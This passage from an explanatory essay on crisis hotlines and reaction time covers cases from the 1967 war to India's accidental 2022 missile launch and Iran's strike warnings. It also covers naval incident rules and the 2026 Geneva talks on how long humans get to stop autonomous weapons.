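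Two governments with 60 hours to decide could complete 60 exchanges if each took an hour, but only one at the pace of October 1962, when an exchange took about a day and a half.

On 10 June Kosygin also used the line to make a threat, warning that the Soviet Union might take military action if Israel did not stop advancing in Syria. Johnson replied that he was pressing Israel to stop, and moved part of the American fleet closer to Syria without telling him. The fighting ended that day, but by then Israel had taken the ground it wanted, so it is hard to say how much the messages helped to end it.

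During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, the American and Soviet governments did not use the hotline for their most dangerous exchange, although it was faster than the channels they chose. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, did use it to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. But his warning that the Soviet Union might send troops on its own went through Ambassador Dobrynin, who read it over the telephone to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, on the night of 24 October. American officials put their forces on alert around the world before midnight. They did not use the hotline to explain the alert because they wanted Soviet intelligence to notice it and worry. Their written reply reached the Soviet embassy before dawn.

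### When nobody answers

A fast link saves little time if the other government will not reply. American officials have run into this repeatedly with China.

- In May 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin to apologise, but Jiang did not take a call until a week after the bombing.
- In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot. The American crew landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. For hours the US ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to return calls, and China held the crew for 11 days.
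- In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister. China refused and said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's adviser on Asia, said in 2021 that the few times the United States had used its crisis line to China, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

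American officials and scholars offer several explanations for why China may not answer a crisis call. Chinese leaders usually want to agree on a position before anyone speaks for them, and the officer beside the telephone may have no authority to say anything. Refusing a call can also express anger. Some Chinese strategists object to crisis links in principle, because they think a reliable way to calm an incident would encourage American forces to operate closer to China. Pakistan turned down India's first approach in May 2025 because it had not yet hit back.

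Better equipment does not help with any of these problems, but an agreement to always accept messages might, even if nobody has permission to answer them. Johnson's note about the *Liberty* would have served most of its purpose without a reply. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts that China had cut the previous year, and senior commanders from both sides spoke in September 2024. They spoke in calm conditions, so this is weak evidence that anyone would pick up in a crisis.

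### The missile India fired by accident

On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which landed in Pakistan. It had no live warhead and killed nobody. Most of the times below come from the Pakistani military and are in Pakistani time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March, 6:43 p.m. | The missile leaves the area of Sirsa in northern India, and Pakistani radar picks it up |
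| About 6:46 | It crosses the border, having turned away from its first course towards an Indian firing range |
| 6:50 | It falls near the town of Mian Channu, 124 km inside Pakistan, and damages a wall |
| 10 March, evening | Pakistan's military spokesman announces the incident and asks India to explain it |
| 11 March, evening | India's defence ministry says a technical malfunction during maintenance caused the launch |

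The Indian crew must have known at 6:43 that a missile had launched. Pakistani officers could see a fast object but did not know what it was, whether it was armed or whether more would follow. They had about four minutes between the border crossing and the impact. A call that reached them three minutes after the launch would have explained the missile as it entered their airspace. Even a call half an hour later would have helped, because Pakistan had longer to make the more dangerous decision of whether to retaliate.

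According to Pakistan, India did not call, although hotlines linked the two armies' directors of military operations and the two foreign ministries. No agreement clearly required a call. A 2005 agreement covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, but BrahMos is a cruise missile. A 2007 agreement covers accidents involving nuclear weapons, but India treats BrahMos as conventional.

Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Indian officers first hurried to shut down their other missile systems to prevent another launch. It also reported that Pakistan prepared a similar missile to strike back, then held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. Pakistan has not publicly confirmed this.

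The known facts are enough to explain Pakistan's restraint. One missile had arrived, it had no warhead, nobody had died, and the two countries were not in a crisis. Like Petrov, Pakistani officers could reason that a real attack would not look like this. That reasoning would have been much harder on 7 May 2025, with Indian missiles already landing in Pakistan. The decision would also have been different if the missile had hit a house, even outside a crisis.

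India dismissed three air force officers in August 2022 for departing from standard procedures. The air force later told a court that the missiles' combat connectors had been left connected when they should have been unplugged. That error is a reason to improve maintenance, but India's silence after the launch was a second failure. A standing rule could require a short first notice within minutes, saying only that a missile had been launched by accident and that more information would follow. Officers could send it before anyone had found the cause or worded an apology.

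### Telling the target before a strike

A government can also give notice of an attack it does intend. Leaders may do this when they feel they must retaliate but want their own public to see the missiles more than they want to kill the enemy's soldiers. Notice gives people more time to take shelter. If nobody dies, the other government is under less pressure to hit back and has more time to decide.

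Iran has given advance notice of missile attacks at least twice. On 8 January 2020, five days after an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. On 23 June 2025, a day after American bombers struck its nuclear sites, it fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American base in Qatar.

| Strike | Confirmed in public | Reported or disputed |
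|---|---|---|
| January 2020, Iraq | The Iraqi prime minister's office said Iran told it shortly after midnight that an attack was starting or about to start, and would hit only places with American forces | How soon the warning reached American commanders, and how much they relied on it |
| June 2025, Qatar | President Trump thanked Iran for "early notice" and said it had prevented deaths and injuries | That Iran sent the notice hours ahead through Qatar and a second diplomatic channel |

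In 2020 Iran sent Iraq a message more than an hour before the first missiles landed, whereas their flight would have taken only a few minutes. No Americans died, though doctors diagnosed more than 100 with brain injuries from the blasts. Trump said the next day that Iran appeared to be standing down. But Iran's notice may not be what saved the troops. American commanders had their own intelligence and had begun moving people out of danger the evening before the attack, and General Mark Milley, the top US officer, thought Iran had meant to kill.

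The 2025 case is stronger evidence, because the president who had to decide how to respond said the notice had mattered. He announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran within hours. But he had other reasons to stop, since he had just declared the American bombing a complete success, and much of the base was already empty.

Giving notice has obvious disadvantages for the attacker, because the target can prepare its interceptors or bomb the launchers before they fire. The target also has to believe that the attack will be as limited as the attacker claims. A more serious problem is that the warning may not reach everyone who needs it. The Iranian crew that shot down the Ukrainian airliner on the night of the 2020 strike was still expecting an American attack, although both governments were already moving towards stopping. The restraint of June 2025 was also brief, as the United States and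 Israel were bombing Iran again eight months later.

### Rules for ships and launches

Some agreements, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, work before any incident occurs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) distinguishes them from traditional arms control because they reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of limiting or cutting weapons.

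The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, was a successful early example of agreed rules. During the 1960s, their warships had repeatedly cut across each other's bows and pointed guns at each other. In May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. The agreement required ships to keep well clear of each other, although it set no fixed distance, and to signal their intentions when manoeuvring nearby. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights on their bridges. Each side also promised three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft, and their officers met privately every year to discuss complaints.

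These rules mainly reduce the time a crew needs to identify what another ship is doing. If crews don't point missile launchers at other ships in mock attacks, a captain who sees one turning has a better idea of what it means. If a ship signals before it turns, the other crew has less to work out.

American navy officials said in the 1980s that incidents had fallen a good deal since the agreement. It also stayed in force through October 1973, when the two navies had about 150 vessels in the Mediterranean and no encounter led to shooting. Better relations in the early 1970s could explain part of the fall in incidents, so the fall does not measure the agreement's effect precisely. The agreement also did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, in a dispute over whether the Americans had a right to sail there.

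The same disagreement weakens the rules between the United States and China. They signed guidelines for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015, yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023. The Soviet navy also gained from rules for safe encounters, because it wanted to sail near American ships. China mostly wants American ships and aircraft to leave, and safer patrols do not help with that.

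Advance notice of missile launches also makes them quicker to identify. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range land-based or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. A radar officer who sees one missile rise from the announced launch area and head for the announced impact area can quickly recognise it as the planned launch. When Russia suspended its part in the last treaty on strategic weapons in 2023, it said it would keep sending these notices, which suggests that it finds them useful. There is no count of the false alarms they have prevented.

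Advance notice helps only if it reaches the person watching the screen, and Norway's did not in January 1995. Nor can a country give notice of an accidental launch, such as India's, because the launch isn't planned.

### Incidents between machines

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed extending the naval approach to autonomous systems. Governments would agree on how their uncrewed ships, aircraft and vehicles should behave near one another. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous systems so others could recognise them, and keeping these systems out of certain areas.

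Agreed rules might have given people more time in the invented case where drone boats started a war by avoiding debris. The boats were patrolling 500 metres apart, a gap that a boat moving at 20 metres a second crosses in 25 seconds. If the two navies had agreed to stay 1,500 metres apart, the crossing would take 75 seconds, giving a supervisor ashore 50 more seconds of warning. A boat could also broadcast a standard signal before a sharp turn, and the other side's software could hold fire unless the boat came closer than 500 metres.

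Such an agreement would avoid one of the main problems with controlling military AI. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear weapons inspectors can take physical measurements, such as counting the neutrons a warhead gives off, and that no comparable test exists for AI. Distance, speed and radio signals can be observed from outside, so neither navy would have to open its software to the other. But a navy planning an attack could send the harmless signal first, so each side would still need a distance at which its boats defend themselves.

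No governments are known to have signed an agreement like this, so the only evidence for it is the naval precedent. The comparison is imperfect because captains in the 1970s could use their judgment to apply "keep well clear" in fog or a narrow strait, whereas engineers would have to turn the phrase into numbers or trust an AI system to interpret it.

Crews may also take more risks around uncrewed machines. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then hit its propeller, and the drone's operators brought it down in the water. Nobody died, and the two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. Their conversation would probably have been much harder if the American aircraft had carried a crew.

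### A link that could survive an attack

Most hotlines connect only two governments, and many depend on networks that could fail in a war. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, has proposed a system called CATALINK to deal with both problems. Leaders would send short messages on simple, secure devices, over a network that could use whatever radio or other connections still worked. CATALINK's designers want rival governments to be able to inspect the technology for backdoors.

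The CATALINK network could connect all nine nuclear-armed states, which would otherwise need 36 separate two-way links. It would protect communication when cables and satellites were failing. It could also make it possible to end a war after the first exchange of weapons, when leaders might have no other way to propose a halt.

Engineers can test whether a message gets through a damaged network, but not whether the leader at the other end will believe it or respond. No government has used CATALINK in a crisis, and it would have changed little in 2001 or 2023, when American officials had working telephones and Chinese officials did not want to talk.

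### What governments decided in Geneva

Governments have also been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 its 128 member states gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument. They put off deciding whether the instrument will be binding.

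The convention works by consensus, so a single state can stop a proposal. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attributes the block to Russia alone. The United States opposed a binding mandate, preferring voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Russia also opposed it, raising procedural objections and arguing that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate also said that states should choose their own forms of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

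Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. By the November conference, it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The two counts used different criteria, so the increase doesn't show how many states changed their position.

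Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that governments had not agreed to start negotiating binding rules immediately. Both reactions are fair, because the experts have a mandate to draw up an instrument for the first time, but the states that resisted a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

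### Would the drafts give anyone time to intervene?

In December 2025 the experts' provisional draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), said states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself. They should also ensure that someone can deactivate it "in a timely manner", or that it can destroy or disable itself. The draft set no minimum time for a person to intervene.

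A limit on how long a weapon may operate does not guarantee a person time to decide. A drone that may operate for one hour can still fire two seconds after it sees a vehicle. An operator who takes ten seconds to deactivate it could cut the patrol short but could not prevent that shot. Under the "and/or" wording, a weapon that disabled itself after an hour might comply even if no one could stop it sooner.

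The later draft kept much of this approach. On 1 September 2026, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch praised the draft's limits on time, space and number of engagements, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. It also asked negotiators to add "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Three days later the group of experts adopted its report by consensus. According to Austria, a few delegations had introduced major changes in the final week, and important paragraphs had disappeared. The chair's summary mentions a requirement for control and human judgment, but no minimum time.

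Delegations also interpreted that requirement in different ways. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said on the last day that "control and human judgment" did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On this reading, a person who set the limits hours earlier would have exercised enough control.

A minimum number of seconds would be hard to write into the text because the text covers so many weapons. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the adopted definition, which covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without an operator's intervention, in a way that kills people. The chair told delegations that a system's purpose and main function do not matter. A ship's gun in automatic mode would probably fall within the definition, even though it is meant to stop missiles. A mandatory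 five-second delay could let a missile sink the ship, so a minimum would need an exemption like the one in the American directive.

Delay between a person's decision and the attack can also be a problem. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use. Someone could correctly approve it as a target in the morning, and an autonomous weapon could hit it in the afternoon with civilians on board. The ICRC wanted to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because these stay military. Earlier drafts included that limit, but the draft report of July 2026 did not.

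The limit on the number of engagements may be the most practical way to give people time. Suppose a drone may attack twice and must then wait for a person to renew its permission. If the software had misidentified the first two targets, the rule would not save them, but it would interrupt a series of mistakes, much as a circuit breaker pauses trading in a falling market. The person could take ten seconds or ten minutes to check what the drone had hit. Defences against incoming missiles could have a much higher limit. The experts could write such numbers into the instrument by 2028 without first agreeing on what "human control" means.
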